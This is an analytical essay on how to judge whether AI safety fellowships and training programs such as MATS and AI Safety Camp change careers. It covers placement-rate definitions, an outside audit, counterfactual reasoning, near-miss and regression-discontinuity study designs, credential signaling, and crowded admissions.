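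The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in AI policy in Europe, reported a placement rate of 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal for donations. The raw numbers let readers check how much the rate depends on a few doubtful cases. Each person accounts for 1.2 percentage points, so if four of the 58 jobs were too doubtful to count, the rate would fall to 65%.

BlueDot Impact states that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. The 25% could include jobs outside AI safety, and it may leave out people who didn't finish their course.

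Even with full definitions, ranking programs by these rates would be a mistake. LASR Labs takes small groups of people who can already write a research paper under supervision, while BlueDot teaches beginners and AI Safety Camp lets people try research alongside a job or degree. A program that admits only people who are nearly ready for a job should have a high placement rate even if it teaches them very little. The 5–10% that Arb Research estimated for AI Safety Camp covers only participants who become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field, so it is not a placement rate.

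### An audit of 17 programs

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programs, audited the evidence 17 of them had published by 2026. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the program's own pages.

| What she looked for | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
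| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the main figure | 2 |

The table's 17 entries cover 14 organisations, because Thomas-Walters counted both Kairos and three programs it runs. She also wrote that Kairos's review covered around 80 people, but 80 was the number it had found to have jobs. Neither point changes the main result. ML4Good was not in the audit, which prompted it to publish its assessment. It still has no comparison group, but it intended to include one for its next cohort.

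Defining a placement before collecting answers takes almost no effort, but it is easy to overlook. The invented program at the start of this section had a choice of five rates between 45% and 94%. If its staff choose a definition after seeing the answers, they will be tempted by the ones that give higher rates, and they may sincerely believe that these are fairer. Committing beforehand to one definition, such as full-time work at a safety organisation 18 months after the program, means they have to report whatever they find.

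The audit also found that the programs with the most money tended to give the fewest details. BlueDot had raised $35 million but published only one percentage, with no explanation. AI Safety Camp had a small budget but commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. LASR Labs and Talos had not published impact reports. Thomas-Walters did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Most of the programs are young, and few have staff trained in evaluation. She offered to help design a study comparing fellows with applicants who had narrowly missed a place.

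### Evaluations that only the funder has seen

Replying to the audit, Kidd disagreed that a lack of published evidence meant a lack of evidence. He said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never shared them publicly. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees, though he didn't claim to have seen those evaluations. He thought AI Safety Camp had been open to an outside assessment, which it commissioned itself, because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had little reason to commission one.

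He thought that Coefficient Giving's evaluations might even be better than independent ones, because the foundation employs many of the people who understand the research best. A count of jobs and papers can't show whether the work makes AI safer. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has been good or bad for safety. Someone has to decide which it is before counting a job in that area as a success.

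Other participants in the discussion were unconvinced. One pointed out that choosing the best available grant and measuring what a program achieves are different skills. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends grants for treating diarrhoea but relies on specialists to measure how well the treatment works. Another argued that if Coefficient Giving had assessed these programs at all, it must have had criteria for a good outcome and could state them, however complicated. Kidd later agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable. He said he would fund one himself if he had no obvious conflict of interest, but he doubted that such a team would be easy to hire.

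Independent evaluation is hard in such a small field. Arb Research disclosed that both of its directors were alumni of AI Safety Camp and had friends in the community. One of its researchers, Sam Holton, investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. The estimate was still unflattering enough to suggest that these ties did not bias it much. Arb published both the report and the disclosure, so readers could take the ties into account.

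Kidd's argument is a good reason to let experts decide what counts as success, but a weaker reason to keep the results private. Coefficient Giving may well have better data than anyone else, since it can ask its grantees for records they wouldn't publish. Its evaluations may also have given it good reasons to keep funding MATS. But an engineer deciding whether to leave a job for a fellowship can't use an unpublished evaluation, and smaller donors and other programs can't learn from it. Nobody outside the foundation can check whether it accounted sensibly for the alumni who never answered.

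The foundation might have legitimate reasons for discretion. One participant suggested that revealing how it makes decisions might distort the process, presumably because applicants would start to aim for its criteria. The foundation could avoid most of that risk by publishing the counts, definitions and response rates without its ranking of grantees. Coefficient Giving has said that applicants for its career funding monitor outcomes in very different ways, and that it is considering a project to set clearer standards. MATS was also working on an updated impact analysis when Kidd replied to the audit.

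## Whether programs cause the careers they report

Even a clearly defined placement rate with no missing answers would describe only what fellows did after a program, not what they would have done without it. MATS makes offers to fewer than 6% of applicants, and people who pass such selection tend to have good prospects anyway. None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison group, so most of the evidence comes from participants' own guesses.

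### When a placement enlarges the field

Suppose Maya, a software engineer, completes a fellowship and takes a job at a safety organisation. The fellowship has made the field larger only if Maya would not have taken such a job without it and the organisation would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

If a fellow was already applying for safety jobs and would have gotten the same one without the fellowship, the program gave her a credential but added nothing to the field. If she had never considered AI safety until she saw the fellowship advertised, the program probably caused her career change.

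But suppose the organisation had another finalist, Tom, who was just as good and would have got the job if Maya had stayed in software. If Tom now gives up on AI safety, the field has exchanged one researcher for another. If he finds a different safety job, he takes it from somebody else, and so on until someone leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. A reader of the Arb Research assessment similarly argued that a good new project takes grant money from the project that was barely good enough to get it, rather than from the next-best one. Maya's contribution is the difference between her and the last person in the chain, which is large if she is exceptional and small otherwise.

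Applying both conditions can shrink a placement figure a great deal. Suppose a program reports 80 placements, and 32 of those people would not otherwise have entered the field. If half of those 32 jobs would have gone to someone equally good, the program has enlarged the field by 16 people.

Nobody has published a proper test of whether employers would have filled the jobs equally well without the programs. 80,000 Hours has come closest, with 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering, though the employer might have found an equally good person. Thomas-Walters suggested looking at how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them, and asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. MATS found a shortage of supervisors in its interviews, which is a reason to doubt that more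 good applicants lead to more junior researchers. If an organisation can supervise only two newcomers, a third good applicant doesn't increase the number it can take on. Former fellows who start organisations are more likely to add jobs than to take existing ones, although they too compete for grants.

### Entry, earlier entry and better work

A program can also help people who would have entered the field anyway, by bringing them in sooner or improving their research. Kidd describes the main goal of MATS as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than getting people hired who otherwise would not be. In a reply to the assessment of AI Safety Camp, he argued that researchers take a long time to train and often depend on scarce mentors for knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move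 to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly research loses value with time. Readers discussing the assessment used a discount rate of 20% a year, so research done next year counts for a fifth less than the same research done now. Ten years of work starting today are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹, or about 4.5 years of work done now, and the same ten years starting a year later are worth about 3.6. At that rate, bringing five people into the field a year early does as much good as bringing in one person who would never have come.

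If later work were not discounted, starting the same ten years of work sooner would add no value. The case for speed therefore depends on the belief that research in the next few years matters far more than later research. Kidd believes this because he expects AI with human-level general abilities within a few years.

### What former fellows say

In the 2024 survey by MATS, 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication much better. The figures for earlier publication are modest for a program that aims at speed, probably because most respondents thought their publication might not have happened at all without MATS and so did not count it as brought forward.

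All of these answers require people to guess what would have happened without MATS. Some who credit the program would have found another mentor within months, and some who think they'd have managed alone may underestimate how much they learned. The critical answers are useful because the respondents had less reason to flatter the program. One former machine learning engineer might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another respondent, who counts as a success on the test of entry, would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

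In the survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the report's most significant finding, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS may be crediting its training for results that come from how well it selects participants.

The finding that people would give up months of income for a place at MATS is ambiguous evidence about whether the program caused their careers. It shows that they were strongly motivated, but motivation doesn't get anyone an hour a week with a senior researcher, and they may have had no good alternative to MATS.

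Founders made the largest claims. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, said that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, was more cautious, saying that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. Founders know their organisations' history better than anyone, and a single new organisation can employ more people than a cohort places in jobs. But MATS chose which founders to quote, and nobody can ask the people who would have started something else.

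According to Arb Research, AI Safety Camp's organisers also count two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programs may be right to claim some credit. If Apollo needed both, removing either would have prevented its founding, so each program's counterfactual effect is the whole of Apollo. As with placements, adding the two effects together would count Apollo twice.

It can be just as hard to tell which steps mattered in an individual career. One reader of the assessment left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course, then did two rounds of MATS, followed by a year of independent research. Even that reader may not know which of these made a difference.

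### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research tracked what participants published, to try to get beyond opinions. Sam Holton, who led the work, took the 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online, and looked for those who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterward, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Holton then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have published anyway. A separate survey asked participants directly.

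| Evidence that the camp produced a new researcher | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without people who had research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Told the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't answer | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton trusted the 7.9% most and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. An edition for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000. A new researcher therefore costs $6,000 if the cheapest edition converts 10% of participants and $60,000 if the most expensive converts 5%. Arb Research's main estimate was $12,000 to $30,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, was paying about $53,000 for a year of someone's training.

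The 7.9% figure is the best published estimate for any of these programs, but the sample is so small that sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. There was also no comparison group. People who sign up for a research camp are already interested in the subject, and some would have published their first paper in the next year or two without it, which would make 7.9% too high as an estimate of the camp's effect. The figure could also be too low, because counting only publications misses people who went into engineering or policy.

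Holton had expected nearly everyone to be on the path to AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many people seemed to have changed direction. The assessment also addressed jobs, warning that if the field is short of money rather than people, producing more researchers will not advance it.

### How alike are the last person in and the first person out?

A program could find a better comparison group among the applicants it narrowly rejected. They wanted to join at the same time as the people it admitted and were nearly as good. If the program's judgements are imprecise, some of them were better than people who got in.

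Lawrence (writing as LawrenceC) argued in *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy* that applications contain little information and that people often do badly in one role and well in a similar one. Lawrence later collected a senior researcher's early and late ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers were. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so the early ratings were accurate for the group as a whole but often wrong for individuals. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

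By a rough calculation, two applicants who start half a point apart will later have swapped places about 40% of the time, and two who start a full point apart will have done so about 30% of the time. This assumes that the changes follow a bell curve and don't depend on the starting rating.

The ratings come from one person looking back, and hindsight may have pulled the remembered early ratings closer to the later ones, making the first impressions look more accurate than they were. Some of the juniors also did improve or stall, so not all of the change in ratings is error. But MATS's analysis of its own admissions, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, points to the same conclusion, describing precise ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork".

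### Regression discontinuity

Thomas-Walters proposed that programs use this imprecision in a regression discontinuity design, a method for measuring the effect of something that people receive only if they score above a cutoff. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt have used it on research grants for early-career scientists, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee on a start-up accelerator. Let S be an applicant's score, c the cutoff and Y the outcome, for example 1 if the person works full time in AI safety 18 months after the decision and 0 if not. The effect of admission at the cutoff is

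τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

E[Y | S = s] is the average outcome of people with score s. The formula takes the average just above the cutoff and subtracts the average just below it. In practice, researchers estimate τ by fitting a line on each side:

Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + gD(S − c) + error

D is 1 for people at or above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The slopes b and g account for better applicants tending to do better, and τ is the remaining jump at the cutoff. If the lower line reaches 55% at the cutoff and the upper line starts at 70%, admission raised borderline applicants' chance of a safety career by 15 percentage points.

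The method works only if nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff. If staff nudge applicants they favour over the cutoff, the people just above it will differ from those just below in ways the score does not measure. Researchers can check for this by looking for a suspicious cluster of applicants just above the cutoff.

Many programs also admit some people below the line and reject some above it. To estimate the effect of admission, researchers must then divide the jump in outcomes at the line by the jump in the chance of admission. If crossing the line raises that chance from 10% to 70%, a 15-point jump in outcomes implies an effect of 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25 points, on people whose admission depended on which side of the line they fell.

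A near-miss comparison leaves out the fitted lines and subtracts the average outcome of the highest-ranked rejected applicants from that of the lowest-ranked fellows. This is easier and needs fewer people, but it slightly overstates the program's effect because the fellows were probably a little better to begin with. If the fellows did no better even with that advantage, that would be good evidence that the program didn't improve their outcomes.

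Rejection can also make the program look more effective than it is. Lawrence had spoken to people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program turned them down. Comparing fellows with people MATS had discouraged would overstate how much the program helped its fellows. But some near-miss applicants go on to another fellowship, and then the comparison measures only how much better MATS is than the alternatives.

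Both methods also fail to show whether a program adds people to the field or only changes who gets the jobs. Suppose 60 fellows and 60 near-miss applicants compete for 80 posts. Without the program, each group would get 40. With it, the fellows get 50 and the others get 30. The comparison would show that 83% of fellows and 50% of near-miss applicants found posts, an apparent effect of 33 percentage points, although 80 people work in the field either way. Only evidence from employers could show whether this is happening.

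### How many people a study needs

Suppose 80% of fellows and 60% of near-miss applicants end up in the field. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 81

The 0.7 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection. A study would need far more people to detect a smaller effect, such as about 293 per group to tell 80% from 70%.

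Regression discontinuity needs several times as many people, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score, and people with higher scores are the ones who get in. If scores are spread evenly around a cutoff in the middle, the squared correlation between score and admission is 0.75. This multiplies the required sample by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or four, so each group needs about 325 people.

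LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people in a round and ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning skills, takes about 30, so neither could run such a study alone. Thomas-Walters suggested pooling applicants across programs, which would produce an average effect for all of them but reveal little about any one program. Readers of a small study may also take "no significant difference" to mean that the program doesn't work, when the study had too few people to detect an effect.

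### Where MATS could draw the line

The composite score that MATS used in summer 2026 is less suited to regression discontinuity than its cutoff suggests. The cutoff determined whose applications mentors would see, not who got a place, and few people near it received an offer. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* implies that, of the 117 applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth of those who passed the cutoff, mentors ranked 15 (13%). About two-thirds of all ranked applicants received offers, so perhaps 9% of the 117 did.

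If MATS raised a fellow's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, crossing the cutoff would raise an applicant's chance by less than two points. A study would need more than 10,000 people on each side of the cutoff to detect that, and a regression discontinuity design would need still more. The whole round had 2,203 applicants. The effect is probably even harder to detect than this suggests, because some of the 15 probably got past the cutoff by a side route rather than by their score.

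Comparing people who received offers with those on the waitlist is far more useful, because mentors had ranked all 63 people on the waitlist too. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out that cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people mentors can rank. Many were waitlisted because places had run out, not because a mentor thought them unsuitable.

The fairest comparison would be within each stream, between the last people to get offers and the first who did not. A stream that ranks only five or ten people is too small for fitted lines, so the study would have to compare these two groups directly. Some streams' rankings have little to do with the composite score. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* offers two explanations, that these mentors see something the score misses or that they are ranking on noise. Ranking on noise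 would make selection worse, but it would help this study because the two groups would be alike.

With 63 people in each group, one round would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. Two rounds would raise that chance above 90%. The analysis should still count anyone later admitted from the waitlist as part of the waitlist group, because otherwise MATS would be moving the luckiest people from one group to the other.

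MATS could study its summer 2024 applicants now instead of waiting for the 2026 applicants' careers to develop. Mentors ranked the 2024 applicants, whose careers since then are largely visible on LinkedIn and in published papers, so the study would not need a survey. MATS would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, since they submitted it for a different purpose. Whoever classifies the careers should not know which applicants became fellows. MATS should also publish its definitions and method before it starts. One participant in the debate about the audit pointed out that a program could otherwise run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was good.

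### The debate over randomised admission

The participant who warned about selective release, who has experience in global health, wanted MATS to go further and choose one cohort by lottery from among its best applicants. Those admitted and those turned away would then differ only by chance, even in qualities that scores don't measure. Kidd objected that very advanced AI is only a few years away, that every cohort counts, and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are unpaid volunteers whom MATS regards as its main clients, and it can't make them work with people they did not choose. The most important results, such as new organisations and leading research roles, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

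These are good reasons not to choose a whole cohort at random, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. As Thomas-Walters replied, such a study would not randomise anyone, impose a fellow on a mentor or make any cohort worse, and the urgency was, if anything, a reason to do it. The emphasis on speed doesn't rule it out either, because a study can compare how long fellows and near-miss applicants took to find their first safety job.

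Kidd also argued that the best applicants would immediately take a job if it were a better option than MATS. This is probably true of most of them, but it shows only that MATS was their best option at the time. A study would measure how much better MATS was than their next-best option, which may have been almost as good or much worse.

The applicant rater from ML4Good, who thinks a few participants account for most of a program's impact, had a different objection. A near-miss study compares the fifteenth-ranked applicant with the sixteenth, but the organisers run the program mainly for the top three, and no rejected applicant is comparable to them. When someone else raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may help applicants near the cutoff most.

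Either view could be right. Suppose a star researcher produces 50 times as much as an ordinary one, and a program brings the star into the field three months early. That is worth 12.5 years of an ordinary researcher's work, more than converting a borderline applicant who then stays for ten years. But this assumes that the program can recognise its stars. The ML4Good rater could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who later performed in the top tenth. In LawrenceC's data, by contrast, the two strongest researchers had looked unremarkable at first, and people like them could easily end up on either side of a cutoff. A near-miss study is still the right one for a funder deciding whether MATS should grow, since the extra places would go to people near the cutoff, but it is much less useful for deciding whether MATS should exist.

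Participants also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One called it "a bit savage" at a critical point in someone's career, since the best applicant could lose a place through bad luck. Another thought that the ranking of the top applicants was already mostly noise, so an open lottery would only make the randomness explicit and might reduce bias. Applicants who lost the draw could receive a certificate saying that they had qualified for it.

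A smaller lottery would meet most of these objections. Mentors could choose their clear favourites as they do now and draw lots only when they could not decide between two people. If 50 mentors did this once in each of two rounds, MATS would have 100 people in each group, enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%. No mentor would have to accept anyone they did not want, and applicants would lose little, because an undecided mentor would otherwise have to find some other way to choose.

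A program could be useful even if a lottery found that it had no effect on careers. Employers with little time to recruit may save much of it by looking first at people MATS has vetted. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

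## A fellowship place as a credential in the AI safety job market

If employers look first at people whom MATS has vetted, a place at MATS has some value even before the program begins. Economists call this signaling. A fellowship's credential signal is what employers infer about someone's ability from admission alone. It is separate from the skills, contacts and papers that a fellow gains during the program, though all of these end up on the same résumé.

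### Spence's model

The standard account of signaling comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Spence imagined two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Both can get any amount of education, which in this example adds nothing to their productivity. To get an amount y of education, the less productive workers must spend y in money and effort, while the more productive ones spend only y/2.

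Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. A less productive worker who gets the education keeps 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education. The employer's belief is then correct, and education doubles these workers' pay even though it taught them nothing.

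Raising the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 wouldn't sort the workers any better, and the productive ones would spend more to clear it. Signaling can make everybody worse off. If half the workers are productive and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With signaling, the productive workers keep less than 1.5 after their costs and the others get 1. But productive workers can gain when there are few of them. If they make up a tenth of the workforce, everyone earns 1.1 without signaling, while a productive worker who clears a bar of 1.2 keeps 1.4. AI safety employers, who think few applicants are good enough, seem closer to the second case.

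The model works only because education is easier for the productive workers. Nobody can buy a place at MATS, but applying takes time, and strong applicants should need fewer attempts. Suppose an application takes 35 hours, and a strong applicant has a one in four chance of an offer while a weak one has a one in 20 chance. On average, the strong applicant would spend 140 hours per offer and the weak one 700. If selection were so noisy that both had a one in ten chance, each would spend 350 hours per offer, and a place would be no evidence that its holder was a strong applicant.

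### Telling the signal from the skill

The near-miss study Thomas-Walters proposed would measure the credential's value as a signal together with the effect of the training, because applicants just above the admission cutoff get both. Education researchers have found cases where the signal can be studied separately, because people with nearly the same skills differ only in whether they hold the certificate.

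Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared the earnings of American workers who had barely passed and barely failed the exam required for a diploma, and found little evidence that the diploma itself raised pay. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, studied a certificate for people who leave high school early. States set different passing standards, so the same score could earn the certificate in one state but not in another. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 percent but had no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts. A credential can evidently matter much more for one group than for another, so neither result can settle what a MATS place is worth.

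To measure how much a fellowship place counts as a credential, researchers could ask hiring managers to rate invented résumés that are identical except that some list a fellowship, with no paper or reference from it. To test whether the training improves skill, a program could give fellows and waitlisted applicants a research task before and after the fellowship, and have graders mark the work without knowing who wrote it. If fellows improved no more than waitlisted applicants but still got many more jobs, the training would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

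People who turn down an offer are also informative, because they were admitted but did not get the training. But only about 18 of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 did not take up a place, and those who decline often have a better option. Near-miss applicants would be a larger group to study. A program could send a random half of them a letter they could show employers, confirming that they had met its standard, and compare the two halves a year later. This would cost almost nothing and would not take a place away from anyone.

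None of the programs audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* had published a study like this, so the public evidence on whether a fellowship signals skill or builds it consists of what alumni and employers say.

### What MATS alumni credited

In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them. It received 123 responses, from cohorts ranging from the first to that summer's.

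| What respondents credited | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the table, but the accompanying written summary puts connections and the résumé at the top and says that alumni named skills less often than "network / credentialing effects". The summary makes sense only if the résumé, connections and references count as one group, which then has 75 mentions, compared with 32 for skills.

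That grouping hides important differences. A mentor who writes a reference has watched the fellow work for three months, so the reference can include information that nobody had at admission. A contact may just tell a fellow about a vacancy. Even a stronger résumé may owe more to a paper written during the program than to the program's name. The credential signal itself therefore accounts for at most part of the 75. Skills were mentioned only two more times than the résumé, so the survey can't establish which helped more people.

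MATS warns that the survey over-represents successful alumni and that their explanations of their own success are subjective. It is hard to tell which answer this favours, because alumni who found that the name didn't help them get work are probably missing, but those who have done well may prefer to credit their skills over a line on their résumé. In the breakdown by cohort, 33 of 106 respondents were from summer 2025. They had barely finished the program or were still in its extension, so they can't have known much about how employers would treat it.

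The employment figures from the same survey are harder to use. The survey lists all 11 respondents from summer 2024 as working for an AI safety organisation, and ten of them as also working for a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap heavily or the responses were miscoded.

### What employers look for

John Teichman, who conducted the 23 hiring interviews for MATS, found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They considered this much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

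On this account, employers value a fellowship mainly because it lets someone observe a candidate over a long period. A respected researcher can then vouch for the fellow, which would help even if the fellow had learned nothing and the employer had never heard of MATS. That recommendation may well be worth more than the training or the credential signal.

Some employers, however, told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can do independent research from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. They also wanted each mentor to fill in a standard evaluation of a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS mentors already score several qualities, but one overall impression accounts for most of the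 variation in those scores, so an employer may not learn much more from a longer form than from a single grade.

Employers may also underestimate how much a familiar name affects them. One person with long experience of hiring in the field recalled hiring four people without the usual background. A résumé reader who did not understand what made them stand out would plausibly have passed over two or three of them. This person said employers know what MATS is and what doing well in it looks like. That familiarity saves time. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single job, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each.

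### How one place helps to get the next

Programs also use each other's signals when choosing fellows. In summer 2026, about 11% of applicants to MATS had a referee from an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a referee, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. They ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee from academic AI research and 4.4% of those with one from an industry other than AI. The most obvious way for a newcomer to get a referee from an AI safety organisation is to work with one first, for instance in another fellowship.

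These references are less useful for predicting who will do well. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from winter 2026. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. In a smaller group of 59 fellows, adding the reference to the central reviewers' scores did not improve the prediction, presumably because the reviewers had noticed the same things as the referee. With so few fellows, all of whom had already passed selection, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

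Returning applicants also do better than first-timers. They made up about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, against 6.2% of first-timers. The difference is still large at the later stage, when mentors choose, although the analysis plays it down. Among empirical applicants whose applications reached the mentors, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers.

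Some returning applicants will have improved in the intervening year, and others may just have learned how to fill in the form. People who came close the first time are also more likely to try again. MATS asks only whether someone has applied before, not when or how far they got, so it can't tell these possibilities apart. In Spence's terms, a second application is a signal because promising people are more willing to make the effort, so it would be some evidence of promise even if the applicant had not changed.

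Simply collecting activities seems to work less well. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had ticked on the form, such as a structured course or a research program. The count predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But an applicant who had completed three fellowships would tick the same box as someone who had completed one, so the result is weak evidence on whether a second fellowship helps.

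### Acceptance rates below 3%

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications. Kidd puts the summer 2025 rate at 4.3% of people who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS received about 50% more completed applications. Many other fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field had written about hiring over the previous three years.

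SPAR was once where people went after the paid fellowships had turned them down. Its applications then rose from 2,400 to 6,000. If it had around 400 places both times, an applicant's chances fell from about one in six to one in 15.

A program's low acceptance rate is a poor measure of how good its fellows are, although it looks impressive on a résumé. If weak applications triple, the rate falls even though the same people get in. The rate also exaggerates how hard it is to get into at least one program. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programs, and each program has 30 places. Every program accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 30% of the applicants get one.

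Filling those 300 places would take 10,000 applications. The two applicants who recorded their time each spent more than 30 hours applying to MATS alone. If the 519 people who received a test, interview or ranking in summer 2026 averaged only 20 hours each, together they spent more than 10,000 hours, or five working years, for 126 offers. Some of that work is useful practice, but much of it repeats what the same people have already done for another program.

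The greater harm is probably that able people give up. Żurek points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later performance. Suppose a program admits the top 5% of applicants by a score whose correlation with true ability is 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the applicants who really are in the top 5% will get in. The program still selects a much better group than a lottery would, which is why the signal is useful to employers. But it rejects about three of its best applicants for every one it admits, and an employer who treats rejection as conclusive will wrongly turn them away too.

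Some of these losses are avoidable. Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, presumably because they consider a weak fellow worse than an empty place. MATS and the other programs could tell near-miss applicants that they met the standard, information most rejection letters leave out. A few programs already do this. Lateral Workshop, a program for newcomers, sends its strongest rejected applicants a different letter. Horizon, which places people in American policy jobs, invites some of its strongest rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and covers the expense.

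### Talent Commons

Kairos has a more ambitious plan to reduce the repetition, a shared database called Talent Commons. *Head of Talent Operations*, a Kairos job advertisement from mid-2026, describes how programs such as MATS, Horizon and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, could use it to pass on promising candidates who had agreed to it. Kairos was still building the platform at the time. The person it hired would bring organisations onto the platform, maintain data quality and match former SPAR fellows with jobs. Kairos saw a gap in job matching because 80,000 Hours finds candidates for senior posts but nobody did the same for junior ones.

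Żurek suggests something similar, and would also let people who nearly got into one program go straight to the interview stage of another. That would be much better for an applicant who was unlucky at MATS than starting again from the first form. It would also make employers less dependent on personal connections.

Sharing records could also make mistakes last longer. Suppose an able applicant has a one in three chance at each of three programs. If each program judges independently, about 30% of such applicants are rejected by all three. If the second and third programs simply follow the first, 67% are. The database would therefore do the most good if it held recommendations and left out rejections, but employers may still start to doubt people who are not in it. Programs also look for different things, so a profile that suits MATS may not suit Constellation's Astra fellowship, and a single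 label such as "near miss" would not record that difference.

### More fellows than supervisors

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Some will be counted more than once, and others will return to a degree or an earlier job, but many of the rest will look for a first job in the field.

More money can't quickly fix the shortage of supervisors that Teichman found, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well. Some larger organisations had room for more people but could not get approval for new posts. Leading AI companies also tend to give their own engineers the jobs that put safety research into products, since outsiders can't learn the companies' systems in a fellowship.

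Automation may make the mismatch worse. Teichman's interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed its code badly, while junior engineers often accept it. Most technical organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research program, a skill many fellowships teach. They expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to study. When a reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, but that it seemed right in outline. Given how much AI systems improved during 2026, the shift may come sooner than the organisations expected.

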